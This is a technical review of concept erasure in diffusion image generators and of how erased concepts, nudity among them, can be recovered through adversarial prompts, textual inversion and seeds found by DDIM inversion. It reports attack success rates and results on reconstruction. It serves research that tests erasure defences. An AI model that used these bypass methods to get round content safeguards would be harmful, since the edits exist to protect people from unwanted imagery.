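# Recovering erased concepts from diffusion models with seeds found by DDIM inversion

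## How concepts are erased from image generators, and what a seed is

Concept erasure techniques change a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as churches, a species of fish, or a particular painter's style. They alter the generator's weights, the numbers set during training, whereas a filter only checks finished pictures. Most of the research concerns Stable Diffusion, an openly released model that turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture.

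An erased concept may not really be gone. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, and Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA*, looked for erased concepts in the random noise from which every generated picture starts. To follow their work, a reader needs to know how a generator turns noise into a picture and which parts of that process erasure changes.

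### From noise to picture

Most of these studies use Stable Diffusion v1.4, a latent diffusion model, which works on a compressed form of the image. An encoder network compresses the image into a latent, an array of 4×64×64 numbers, and a decoder network turns a latent back into pixels. A latent has 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than the 786,432 in a colour image of 512×512 pixels.

Training starts from the clean latent z_0 of a real picture and mixes noise into it by a fixed recipe:

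z_t = √ᾱ_t z_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε

Here ε is an array of the same size as the latent, and each of its entries is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). As the step number t goes from 0 to T, the schedule ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0, so z_t changes from nearly all picture to nearly all noise. A network called the U-Net takes z_t, t and an encoding c of the caption, and outputs ε_θ(z_t, t, c), an estimate of the noise ε. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² small on average.

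Generation runs the other way. The software draws a fresh latent z_T from the standard normal distribution, and this latent is the seed. (Many programs use the same word for the integer that starts their random number generator. Here it always means the noise itself, all 16,384 numbers.) The model then removes the noise in small steps. DDIM sampling, short for denoising diffusion implicit models, does so without any further randomness, and Xiang and colleagues write each step as two operations. The first solves the mixing formula for the clean latent, with the network's estimate in place of the true noise:

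ẑ_0 = (z_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) ε_θ(z_t, t, c)) / √ᾱ_t

The second mixes the same estimated noise back in, at the slightly lower level that belongs to the previous step:

z_(t−1) = √ᾱ_(t−1) ẑ_0 + √(1−ᾱ_(t−1)) ε_θ(z_t, t, c)

An estimate ẑ_0 made from nearly pure noise is little more than a blur, so the sampler takes small steps that let the network revise it. At t = 0 the sampler reaches a clean latent, which the decoder turns into an image.

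Unlike samplers that add new noise at every step, DDIM adds none, so with fixed weights the same seed and prompt always give the same picture. The prompt and the seed are separate inputs, and both affect what the picture shows.

### How the prompt gets in

A text encoder turns the words of the prompt into vectors, called embeddings, which enter the U-Net at its cross-attention layers. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes how these layers work. Two matrices, W_k and W_v, convert each embedding c into a key W_k c and a value W_v c. The layer computes queries from the partly generated image and compares them with the keys to map which words are relevant to which regions. It then feeds the values of the matching words into each region. The rest of the U-Net processes image features and does not use the embeddings directly.

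In practice the prompt's influence needs amplifying, and classifier-free guidance does this. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and another with the null text, the empty prompt ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + w [ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)]

With w = 1, the guided prediction is the plain prompted prediction, and above 1 the picture follows the prompt more strictly. With w = 0, the prompt has no effect. The model still generates a picture under the null text, but the seed alone determines which one.

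### Three ways to take a concept out

The obvious way to remove a concept is to retrain the model without pictures of it. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was an attempt to do this for explicit images, and its training took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran it on 4,703 test prompts and counted 417 images with nudity, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Filtering the output takes far less compute, but anyone with the code can turn the filter off. The remaining approach was to edit the weights of the finished model.

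Their own method, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), starts from the distribution of pictures one would like to have:

P_new(x) ∝ P_orig(x) / P_orig(c|x)^η

Each picture x keeps its old probability, divided by a power of the probability that it counts as an instance of the concept c. The exponent η sets the strength. Bayes' rule splits log P(c|x) into log P(x|c) − log P(x) plus a constant. A diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to a scale factor, the gradient of such a log-probability, so the wish translates into a target for the network:

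ε_new(z_t, t, c) ← ε_orig(z_t, t, ∅) − η [ε_orig(z_t, t, c) − ε_orig(z_t, t, ∅)]

This is the guidance formula with a negative w. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the two predictions on the right, and training moves the prediction of the edited copy, called the erased model, towards their combination. Training requires only the concept's name, with no pictures. After "church" is erased, the word steers the sampler away from churches.

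The formula sets a target for the network's prediction under the prompt c but none for its prediction under the null text. How the null-text prediction changes depends on which weights the training may alter. ESD-x alters only the cross-attention layers, which removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt contains his name and leaves other painters' styles nearly intact. ESD-u alters all the other layers, which also removes traces of Van Gogh from pictures in other styles. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for named artists and ESD-u for objects and nudity.

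UCE (Unified Concept Editing) involves no training at all. It replaces W_k and W_v with new matrices that send the embedding of an unwanted concept where the embedding of a harmless one used to go, for instance an artist's name to "art". With c_i for the concepts to erase, a_i for their replacements and c_j for the concepts to preserve, the new matrix W minimises

Σ_i ‖W c_i − W_old a_i‖² + Σ_j ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

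This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution that takes less than a minute to compute. The rest of the U-Net, including every layer that shapes visual details such as façades and brushstrokes, does not change. Gandikota and colleagues could erase about 100 artists at once before image quality suffered.

*SalUn* (saliency unlearning; Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) first chooses which weights to change by computing the gradient of the ordinary training loss on pictures of the concept. A large gradient means that the model's handling of those pictures depends strongly on that weight. By default, SalUn edits the half of the weights with the larger gradients and freezes the rest. During retraining, one loss term ties the concept's prompt to mismatched images, while a second preserves performance on everything else. The edited weights can be in any layer, so SalUn can change deeper parts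 of the network than UCE can. Still, the first loss term works by changing what the network predicts in response to a prompt.

### Testing by prompt

The usual test is to prompt the erased model with the concept's name, generate a few hundred images and use a classifier to measure what share of them still show the concept. The table gives this share for churches and for tench, a freshwater fish.

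| Model | Measured by | Church | Tench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Gandikota and colleagues (ESD) | 73.8% | 78.4% |
| ESD-u | Gandikota and colleagues (ESD) | 54.2% | 9.6% |
| ESD | Fan and colleagues | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| UCE | Gandikota and colleagues (UCE) | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| SalUn | Fan and colleagues | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The two ESD rows differ widely on churches, although both teams used almost the same prompt and the same type of classifier. The difference is larger than the gap between rival methods, so rankings from this test are somewhat suspect. The ESD paper itself reports that the method sometimes removed only the crosses and left the building. For painting style, 13 participants rated how likely a picture was to be the work of a given artist, on a scale from 1 to 5. Imitations by the original model averaged 3.21, and pictures from ESD-x averaged 1.12.

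Based on results like these, the ESD paper claimed that its erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but later work contradicted it. A fixed list of prompts tests only the phrasings its writers thought of. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that such lists can overestimate robustness, because erased models still generate the concept when the wording is indirect or adversarial.

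UnlearnDiffAtk automates the search for that wording. Attacks of this type make small changes to a prompt and keep those that bring the erased model's predictions closer to the concept. Earlier versions needed the original model as a guide, but UnlearnDiffAtk instead uses a diffusion model's ability to act as a classifier. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 50 church prompts against several erased models. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a classifier finds the concept in the output, was 60% for ESD and 62% for SalUn, which had let through 0.4% under plain prompts. With Van Gogh's style, the rate was 36% for ESD and 96% for UCE.

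In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024), Pham and colleagues test whether a learned embedding can recover an erased concept. They use textual inversion to learn the embedding from a handful of example pictures, then put it in the prompt in place of the concept's name. They generate 500 images with the name and 500 with the embedding, and compare how often a classifier finds the object in each batch. The embedding raised this rate for four erasure methods, and only the paper's own method resisted the attack.

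### Hardened methods, and what they leave open

Developers of erasure methods responded by including the attack in training. AdvUnlearn, by Zhang and colleagues, alternates between finding a prompt that revives the concept and adjusting the weights until that prompt fails too. An extra loss term keeps unrelated images intact. The method worked best when it changed only the text encoder, so an AdvUnlearn model keeps the original U-Net. Against AdvUnlearn, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on only 6% of church prompts and 2% of Van Gogh prompts.

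Textual inversion did better against the same defence, at 36% for churches and 24% for tench. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger search space of continuous embeddings. They add that a learned embedding can also represent objects absent from the model's training data, so success with textual inversion is weaker evidence that the erased concept remains in the model than it first appears.

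*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) uses two separate stages. The first searches widely for ways to recover the concept, and the second erases it in a single round of fine-tuning. According to *SuMa* (2025), STEREO withstands the textual-inversion probe but somewhat reduces image quality.

ESD and UCE have since become the standard baselines, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses both. Among newer work, *FlowErase-RL* (2026) extends erasure to flow-matching models, while *Empty SPACE* (2026) and *TEA* (2026) refine the older methods and still change the parts of the model that take in text. *Empty SPACE* computes a UCE-like edit that leaves the cross-attention matrices sparse, and *TEA* retrains the text encoder so that it embeds prompts for the concept among harmless ones.

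According to Xiang and colleagues, attackers and defenders have pushed each other into treating erasure as cutting a link between words and pictures. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two things an erasure method might achieve. It might disturb the guidance that leads from the prompt to the concept, or it might lower the probability, possibly to zero, that the model produces the concept without a prompt. Either type of model can pass a test that uses prompts. Some probes already use inputs other than text, for instance by giving the erased model part of a picture to complete. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) summarises their results as showing that many methods leave traces behind.

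Even when text prompts no longer produce an erased concept, some seeds might. Rusanovsky and colleagues propose that a properly erased model should have no seed that is both probable under the normal distribution and able to produce a good picture of the concept. Under DDIM sampling, one can check this, given a way to work back from a picture to its seed.

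## Finding the seed of a given image by inversion

Inversion works back from an image to a seed from which the model generates it. It starts from the image's clean latent z_0 and undoes the sampling steps in reverse order, from z_0 to z_1, then to z_2, and so on up to the seed z_T. Because DDIM sampling is deterministic, each step is an equation linking z_t and z_(t−1), which one can try to solve for z_t.

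### The exact backward step

Combining the two formulas of a DDIM step and rearranging gives

z_t = C1 z_(t−1) + C2 ε_θ(z_t, t, c)

where

C1 = √(ᾱ_t / ᾱ_(t−1))

C2 = √(1−ᾱ_t) − √(ᾱ_t (1−ᾱ_(t−1)) / ᾱ_(t−1))

Both coefficients depend only on the noise schedule. C1 is slightly below 1, so it shrinks the previous latent. C2 is a small positive number that sets how much noise the step adds.

The formula is exact, but it is circular. The unknown z_t stands on the left and again on the right, as the input to the U-Net, and no algebra can solve a large neural network for its input. Standard DDIM inversion gets round this by feeding the network the latent that is already known:

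z_t ≈ C1 z_(t−1) + C2 ε_θ(z_(t−1), t−1, c)

If the steps are small, neighbouring latents differ little, so the two noise predictions should be close. Xiang and colleagues give the network the step number t−1 in this approximation, while other papers use t.

### One step in numbers

A one-dimensional example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the clean data are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.25. This case needs no network, because the best possible noise estimate has a simple formula:

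ε(z_t, t) = √(1−ᾱ_t) z_t / (0.25 ᾱ_t + 1 − ᾱ_t)

The denominator is the variance of z_t. Let ᾱ fall from 0.9 to 0.8 in one step, and let z_(t−1) = 1. At ᾱ = 0.9 the noise estimate is 0.3162/0.325 = 0.973 times the latent, and at ᾱ = 0.8 it is 0.4472/0.4 = 1.118 times the latent. The coefficients are

C1 = √(0.8/0.9) = 0.9428

C2 = √0.2 − √(0.8 × 0.1/0.9) = 0.4472 − 0.2981 = 0.1491

The approximation uses the estimate at the known latent:

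z_t ≈ 0.9428 × 1 + 0.1491 × 0.973 = 1.088

The exact equation is z_t = 0.9428 + 0.1491 × 1.118 z_t = 0.9428 + 0.1667 z_t, which gives

z_t = 0.9428 / (1 − 0.1667) = 1.131

Sampling back from the approximate value gives (1.088 − 0.1667 × 1.088)/0.9428 = 0.962 instead of the starting value of 1, so a single step loses almost 4% of the value. This is a long step, though. In a fifty-step inversion, ᾱ falls by only about 0.02 per step on average.

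There is an easy repair. Put 1.088 into the right-hand side of the exact equation, take the result, and put that in again:

0.9428 + 0.1667 × 1.088 = 1.124

0.9428 + 0.1667 × 1.124 = 1.130

0.9428 + 0.1667 × 1.130 = 1.131

Mathematicians call this fixed-point iteration because the solution is the value that the substitution leaves unchanged. Each round shrinks the error by a factor of six, because the right-hand side changes by 0.1667 when z_t changes by 1. In a real model, the number corresponding to 0.1667 is C2 times the sensitivity of the noise prediction to its input. Repeated substitution converges to a solution if this number stays below 1, but can diverge if it is above 1.

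### How the errors add up

Dividing the exact step by √ᾱ_t shows where the error comes from. With σ_t = √((1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t), the ratio of noise to picture, it becomes

z_t/√ᾱ_t = z_(t−1)/√ᾱ_(t−1) + (σ_t − σ_(t−1)) ε_θ(z_t, t, c)

Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) recognised this form as Euler's method in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. Euler's method is the simplest way to follow a curve numerically, by repeatedly moving a short distance in a straight line and then finding the new direction. The sampler takes its direction from the noisier end of each step, while standard inversion takes it from the cleaner end. The two directions agree only when the path is straight. On a curved path, an inversion step produces a slightly wrong latent, and the next step predicts the noise from that latent and adds its own error.

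Shorter steps reduce the total error, because halving a step's length cuts its error to about a quarter and only doubles the number of steps. Song and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by inverting test images and regenerating them with the same number of steps in both directions. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 1,000. Researchers usually report such errors as PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which equals 10 log₁₀(1/error) in decibels and is higher when two images match more closely pixel by pixel. The three results are about 19, 26 and 40 dB.

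Those pictures came from a model that takes no prompt. Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023) report in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models* that classifier-free guidance makes inversion much harder. Stable Diffusion's default guidance strength is w = 7.5, which multiplies any error in the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions by 7.5 at each step. Inverting with guidance produced visual artefacts, and the recovered seed could fall outside the normal distribution that seeds should come from. With w = 1, the seed looked more like ordinary noise but gave only a rough copy of the picture.

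Mokady and colleagues consider the accumulated error negligible in models that use no prompt. Xiang and colleagues inverted a picture in an erased painting style with the null text, and the reconstruction came fairly close to the original but lost the style. The two findings may be compatible, since a small average error can still blur brushwork. Xiang and colleagues' method, TINA, keeps the null text and solves the exact equation by gradient descent.

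### ReNoise: solving each step better

Most inversion methods come from photo editing. To turn a cat in a real photograph into a tiger without changing the sofa, an editor first finds a seed that reproduces the photograph, then changes the prompt. *ReNoise* (Garibi, Patashnik and colleagues, 2024) applies repeated substitution to this problem. At each step, it guesses z_t, feeds the guess to the U-Net, uses the predicted noise to compute a better z_t from the same z_(t−1), and repeats. Its first guess uses the step number t, which would halve the initial error in the one-dimensional example.

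No theorem guarantees that the substitutions converge for an arbitrary network, so Garibi and colleagues measured the shrinking factor on SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion v1.4. They found it consistently below 1. Apart from the first step, it was largest near the clean end of the path, so they recommend skipping the refinement in the early steps. Across 32 images, the distance between successive guesses fell exponentially. Individual guesses still overshot at times, so the method averages several of them.

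To make the comparison fair, each row of the table uses 100 U-Net evaluations in total for inversion and regeneration, since these evaluations account for nearly all the computing time. The model is SDXL with DDIM sampling, and the test images come from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs.

| Inversion steps | Extra substitutions per step | Sampling steps | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 26.0 dB |
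| 90 | 0 | 10 | 20.2 dB |
| 25 | 2 | 25 | 29.6 dB |
| 20 | 3 | 20 | 29.9 dB |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 28.2 dB |

Twenty long steps, each solved accurately, gave less than half the squared error of fifty short steps solved roughly. Using more steps for inversion than for sampling made the results worse, because inversion has to undo the particular sampler that will regenerate the picture, and 90 small steps do not undo 10 large ones. Solving each step more accurately helped even more on SDXL Turbo, a model trained to generate in very few steps. Plain inversion reached 11.8 dB on that model, nine extra substitutions raised this to 19.7 dB, and averaging raised it to 21.5 dB.

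With DDIM sampling, ReNoise can change only the latents on the way to the seed, not the weights or the prompt, so the seed must contain everything specific to the picture. Rusanovsky and colleagues chose ReNoise as their main method for erased models and used each picture's caption as the prompt.

ReNoise has an option that nudges the predicted noise towards the statistics of uncorrelated normal noise, because inversion tends to leave traces of the picture in it. On SDXL Turbo this lowered reconstruction quality by about 3 dB. The option also pushes the recovered seeds towards looking normally distributed, so anyone estimating how probable they are should check whether it was on. A second option, for samplers that add fresh noise at every step, adjusts that noise as well. Solving each sampling step for the added noise can reproduce the picture exactly, whatever the network predicts. Garibi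 and colleagues make only a partial correction, because the full one left too much of the picture in the added noise and made editing harder. DDIM adds no noise, so it cannot be made to reproduce the picture this way.

### Null-text inversion: adjusting the empty prompt

Mokady and colleagues left the seed alone and changed something else. They first run plain DDIM inversion with w = 1 and keep the whole path from z_0 to z_T. Then they sample from that z_T with full guidance. Guidance would normally pull the latents off the recorded path, so at every step they adjust the embedding ∅_t of the empty prompt to minimise

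‖z*_(t−1) − z_(t−1)(z_t, ∅_t, c)‖²

Here z* is the recorded path, and the second term is the latent that the guided sampler reaches. Each step has its own embedding, initialized from the previous step's result. The weights and the embedding c of the real prompt do not change.

On 100 captioned photographs, this method reached nearly the highest PSNR that Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder allow. The optimization had difficulty converging when all steps shared a single adjusted embedding, which suggests that the method needs the flexibility of many separate embeddings. The method also worked when Mokady and colleagues gave each photograph a random caption from another picture. Those captions didn't describe the photographs, so the seed and the adjusted embeddings together had to encode the image.

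Adjusting the embeddings helps with photo editing but confounds a test of erasure. If an erased model reproduces a church from a seed and fifty adjusted embeddings, some of the information about the church may come from the embeddings, much as a learned word can describe an object that the model never saw in training. A test that fixes the text input and recovers only a seed avoids this problem.

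*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) avoids the fitting by showing that the prompt's own embedding approximates the adjusted one. With c in place of ∅, the guidance formula becomes ε_θ(c) + w [ε_θ(c) − ε_θ(c)], which reduces to the prompted prediction ε_θ(c). This adds no picture-specific information through the text, but it also doesn't correct the DDIM error. Garibi and colleagues point out that the result is essentially plain DDIM inversion. In their timings on Stable Diffusion, both methods took 9 seconds per image, ReNoise with one extra substitution took 13 seconds, and null-text inversion took 3 minutes for a result of similar quality to ReNoise.

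### The continuous limit

All these methods assume that there is a seed to find. The reason to expect one comes from making the steps infinitely small, so that the chain of latents becomes a smooth path. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, described this limit with an ordinary differential equation (ODE), the probability-flow ODE:

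dz = [f(z, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇ log p_t(z)] dt

The functions f and g describe how training mixes noise into the data, and p_t is the probability density of the latents at noise level t. The U-Net's noise prediction, once rescaled, gives the gradient ∇ log p_t. The equation contains no randomness, but its latents have the same distribution at every noise level as those of the random noising process. Solving it from high noise to low turns Gaussian noise into data, and solving it in the opposite direction turns each data point into a seed.

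The map between seeds and clean latents is one-to-one if the velocity, the whole expression in brackets, changes with position no faster than some fixed rate (a Lipschitz condition). A standard theorem then guarantees that exactly one path passes through any given point at any given time. Paths therefore never merge, so different seeds lead to different clean latents, and following the path from any clean latent to the noisy end finds its seed. Song and colleagues accordingly treat the ODE as an invertible model, and *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) notes that one can also track how the ODE stretches and compresses volumes.

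This argument depends only on the smoothness of the network, not on what it has learned, so it holds for both the original model and an erased one, with or without a prompt. Every clean latent therefore has a seed in any such model, which limits what we can conclude from the existence of a seed.

The seed may also be extremely improbable. In the one-dimensional example, the full path from ᾱ = 1 to ᾱ = 0 doubles every value, because it raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1. A clean value of 5, ten standard deviations from the mean, therefore has a seed of 10, which is equally far out and would practically never be drawn by chance.

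The theorem also does not guarantee that a picture keeps its seed when the model's weights change. Song and colleagues argue that, with enough data, a large enough network and accurate training, the data distribution alone determines each picture's seed, so two perfectly trained models would give the same picture the same seed. Erasure deliberately moves a model away from the original data distribution, so the seed of a church picture can change too.

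### What carries over to a real model

Real samplers take finite steps, which *Minimax Optimality of the Probability Flow ODE for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as a time-discretisation of the ODE. Their seeds therefore differ from those given by the exact ODE solution. In the worked step, the ODE scales the latent in proportion to its standard deviation, from 1 to √(0.4/0.325) = 1.109, whereas the exact inverse of the DDIM step was 1.131. One DDIM step back from 1.109 gives 0.981, so even a perfect solution of the ODE would not reproduce the starting value with this sampler. The ODE solution and the exact DDIM inverse converge as the steps get shorter.

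Long steps also weaken the guarantee. If the shrinking factor is below 1 everywhere, the exact backward equation has one solution and the sampler is still one-to-one. Otherwise, the equation may have several solutions or none. The measurements by Garibi and colleagues are reassuring here, but they cover only the latents that the method visited in an ordinary SDXL model with nothing erased.

The decoder sets a separate limit on reconstruction. The one-to-one map connects seeds with clean latents, which the decoder must still turn into images. The encoder's compression loses fine detail before inversion starts, so even a perfect seed returns only what the decoder can rebuild from z_0. Mokady and colleagues treat the autoencoder's reconstruction as the upper bound for their method and judge it quite accurate in most cases. The erasure methods described above don't change the image encoder or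 decoder, so the original and erased models share the same bound on PSNR.

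## How closely erased models reproduce concept images

Rusanovsky and colleagues (CVPR 2025) used inversion to test their hypothesis that an erased model should have no seed that is both likely and able to produce a high-quality picture of the concept. A model fails if it has even one such seed. They judged quality by comparing pictures, and likelihood by the seed NLL and the relative distance d_N.

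In their terms, a model has forgotten an image when it can no longer generate it with reasonable likelihood, and has forgotten a concept when this holds for every image of the concept. Memory covers any image the model can generate, whether the image was in the training data or comes from generalisation. This definition is so broad that a model able to rebuild any image from a likely seed would count as remembering every image.

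### The design

All the erased models descend from Stable Diffusion v1.4. Four of the nine erasure methods are ESD, UCE, SalUn and AdvUnlearn. The other five are:

- FMN (Forget-Me-Not) and AC (ablating concepts), which retrain the U-Net to redirect its output
- Scissorhands, which, like SalUn, uses gradients to find the weights that matter most for the concept
- SPM (concept-SemiPermeable Membrane), which attaches a small adapter to the model
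- EraseDiff, which fine-tunes the model to remove the influence of chosen data

The six concepts are churches, tench, parachutes, garbage trucks, Van Gogh's style and nudity. Rusanovsky and colleagues tested each method only on concepts that its developers had targeted. Seven methods cover churches and tench, and six cover Van Gogh. They tested UCE only on Van Gogh and nudity, and AC only on Van Gogh. In all, they tested 42 erased models.

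The pictures and classifiers followed the protocol in *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which introduced UnlearnDiffAtk. In that protocol, GPT-4 writes 50 prompts for each object, and the experimenters check that the original model can draw the object from them. A standard image classifier then checks each output for the object. For painting style, the classifier chooses among 129 styles. The target pictures normally come from Stable Diffusion v1.4. If the church pictures in the inversion test did too, the original model had already generated each of them from an ordinary seed, which makes them easier to reproduce than photographs of real churches.

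For each picture tested, ReNoise found its seed in the erased model, using the caption as the prompt. The model then generated a new picture from that seed. The new picture was compared with the original and run through the classifier.

The researchers ran the same steps on the original model as a control. They also inverted captioned COCO photographs that don't show the concept, to measure how likely the seeds of unrelated images are.

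### What 29 decibels looks like

Take a grey picture of four pixels with brightness values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose the regenerated picture has 0.24, 0.47, 0.70 and 0.85. The differences are 0.04, 0.03, 0 and 0.05, so the mean squared error is

(0.0016 + 0.0009 + 0 + 0.0025) / 4 = 0.00125

and the PSNR is 10 log₁₀(1/0.00125) = 29.0 dB. The typical error is the square root of 0.00125, or about 3.5% of the brightness range. On the usual scale of 256 levels, that is nine levels, which is hard to see in most pictures. An extra 3 dB halves the squared error. Rusanovsky and colleagues count 25 dB or more as high quality.

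Because PSNR averages over all pixels, it can miss damage in a small area. A copy that is off by 0.3 at every pixel in a patch covering 1% of the picture, and perfect elsewhere, still scores 30.5 dB. If that patch contained the fish's head, a classifier might no longer find a tench. The detection rate, which is the share of regenerated pictures in which the classifier finds the concept, can reveal such damage.

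### The scores

The table gives the mean PSNR and detection rate from the supplement by Rusanovsky and colleagues. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

| Model | Church | Tench | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.71 dB, 96% | 31.41 dB, 78% | 27.61 dB, 88% |
| ESD | 28.76 dB, 96% | 31.41 dB, 78% | 27.27 dB, 88% |
| FMN | 28.75 dB, 96% | 31.41 dB, 78% | 27.46 dB, 88% |
| SPM | 28.74 dB, 96% | 31.41 dB, 78% | 27.59 dB, 88% |
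| AdvUnlearn | 28.74 dB, 96% | 31.40 dB, 78% | 27.17 dB, 88% |
| SalUn | 28.74 dB, 96% | 31.41 dB, 76% | – |
| EraseDiff | 28.73 dB, 96% | 31.41 dB, 76% | – |
| Scissorhands | 28.71 dB, 96% | 31.41 dB, 76% | – |
| UCE | – | – | 27.56 dB, 88% |
| AC | – | – | 27.60 dB, 88% |

Every erased model reproduces the church images at least as well as the original model does. The scores span only 0.05 dB, a difference of about 1% in squared error. On tench, the scores are nearly identical. With 50 images per object, the difference between 76% and 78% detection is one image.

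With plain prompts, Zhang and colleagues found a church in 14% of ESD's images and a tench in 2%, compared with 52% and 42% for FMN, a weaker method. With recovered seeds, both methods produce a church in 96% of images and a tench in 78%, the same rates as the original model. The captions still name the erased object, so the change of seed accounts for the difference. ESD keeps churches out of most images that start from random noise, but the model can still generate one from a suitable seed.

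The original model's detection rate on tench is only 78%, although its PSNR is higher there than on churches. The classifier must have failed to recognise some of the fish, either in the original images or after inversion and regeneration. Erasure is not the cause, since the original model has as many misses as the erased models. The classifier probably needs small details to tell one species of fish from another, whereas a church is recognisable from its outline.

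### Why brushstrokes and bricks score lower

The scores differ much more between concepts than between models. The original model scores lowest on Van Gogh (27.6 dB), followed by churches (28.7), garbage trucks (29.0), tench (31.4), parachutes (32.5) and nudity (34.2). Rusanovsky and colleagues attribute the differences between concepts to texture. Van Gogh's pictures are full of brushstrokes and church walls have many bricks with distinct contours, while most of a parachute picture is sky of nearly uniform colour.

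This fits how PSNR works. If a regenerated brick edge lands one pixel to the side, a line of pixels changes from light to dark and the squared error jumps. A patch of sky can shift by several pixels with no measurable effect. The encoder also discards fine detail before inversion begins. Both problems affect the original model as much as the erased ones, so a low score for Van Gogh is weak evidence of how well a method erased his style. Judging that requires comparing models on the same pictures.

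### Checks with other inversion methods

The score also depends on how the tester inverts the image. For one church picture, the chosen ReNoise setting gave 26.3 dB, but more rounds of refinement at each step lowered it to 16.9 dB. Garibi and colleagues found that extra refinement generally helped on SDXL, but that result does not carry over here. Using one setting for all models keeps the comparison fair, though the absolute scores partly reflect the choice of method.

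Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment with null-text inversion, which adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt at each step. They tested four erasure methods on one concept, nudity.

| Model | ReNoise | Null-text inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.21 dB, 100% | 30.08 dB, 99% |
| FMN | 34.23 dB, 100% | 30.16 dB, 99% |
| UCE | 34.22 dB, 100% | 30.02 dB, 98% |
| Scissorhands | 34.32 dB, 100% | 28.92 dB, 97% |
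| SalUn | 34.05 dB, 100% | 26.98 dB, 86% |

They attribute the general drop to ReNoise being the better inversion method, and conclude that their analysis holds with either. That is fair for the broad claim, since even SalUn's model still reproduces the concept in 86% of cases. But the models no longer score alike, and SalUn's falls 3.1 dB below the original, about twice the squared error. It did worse even though the adjusted embeddings can themselves carry information about the picture. SalUn evidently changed something that matters for reconstruction, and ReNoise almost entirely compensates for it.

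Another test used Flux, a newer generator built on a transformer instead of a U-Net, with an inversion method made for such models. On parachute images, the original Flux scored 34.02 dB and a version edited with UCE scored 34.01 dB. This extends the finding to another architecture but adds little evidence about erasure, because earlier work had found that UCE does not erase concepts effectively in Flux.

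### What equal scores can establish

The near-identical scores are good evidence that the erased models can still turn a seed into a picture of a church as sharp as before. This was to be expected for some methods. An AdvUnlearn model, for example, still has the original U-Net, including all the layers that draw churches.

It is harder to go from a usable path to an untouched one. Exact inversion compensates for changes in the model, as the one-dimensional example of a single DDIM step shows. There the exact backward step took the value 1 to 1.131. Suppose erasure now adds 1 to every noise estimate, which is a gross error. The backward equation becomes

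z_t = 0.9428 + 0.1491 × (1.118 z_t + 1)

and its solution is 1.310. Sampling from 1.310 with the same faulty estimate gives

(1.310 − 0.1667 × 1.310 − 0.1491) / 0.9428 = 1.00

The damaged model returns the starting value perfectly, and the damage shows only in the seed, which has moved from 1.131 to 1.310. Good reconstruction would therefore occur whether erasure had changed nothing or had changed a great deal in a way that inversion can undo. Xiang and colleagues even obtained recognisable copies from a network with random weights. The hypothesis must therefore be tested mostly through its claim about likelihood, because that claim concerns the seed.

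In the AdvUnlearn experiments by Zhang and colleagues, erasing churches with Scissorhands raised the FID from 16.70 to 68.02. FID measures how far the statistics of generated pictures lie from those of real ones, so ordinary prompts now gave much poorer pictures. Yet a Scissorhands model reproduces churches at a PSNR of 28.71 dB, the same as the original model. If PSNR does not reflect this much damage to a model's general ability to draw, it probably does not reflect the loss of one concept either.

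For the same reason PSNR cannot rank erasure methods on churches. Against UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack by adversarial prompts, Zhang and colleagues measured these attack success rates on church prompts:

| Erasure method | Attack success rate | PSNR with recovered seeds |
|---|---|---|
| FMN | 96% | 28.75 dB |
| SPM | 94% | 28.74 dB |
| SalUn | 62% | 28.74 dB |
| ESD | 60% | 28.76 dB |
| EraseDiff | 52% | 28.73 dB |
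| Scissorhands | 6% | 28.71 dB |
| AdvUnlearn | 6% | 28.74 dB |

The methods differ by 90 percentage points under the attack but by only 0.05 dB in PSNR. The right-hand column therefore would not help a developer choose the method that best protects a public service against hostile prompts.

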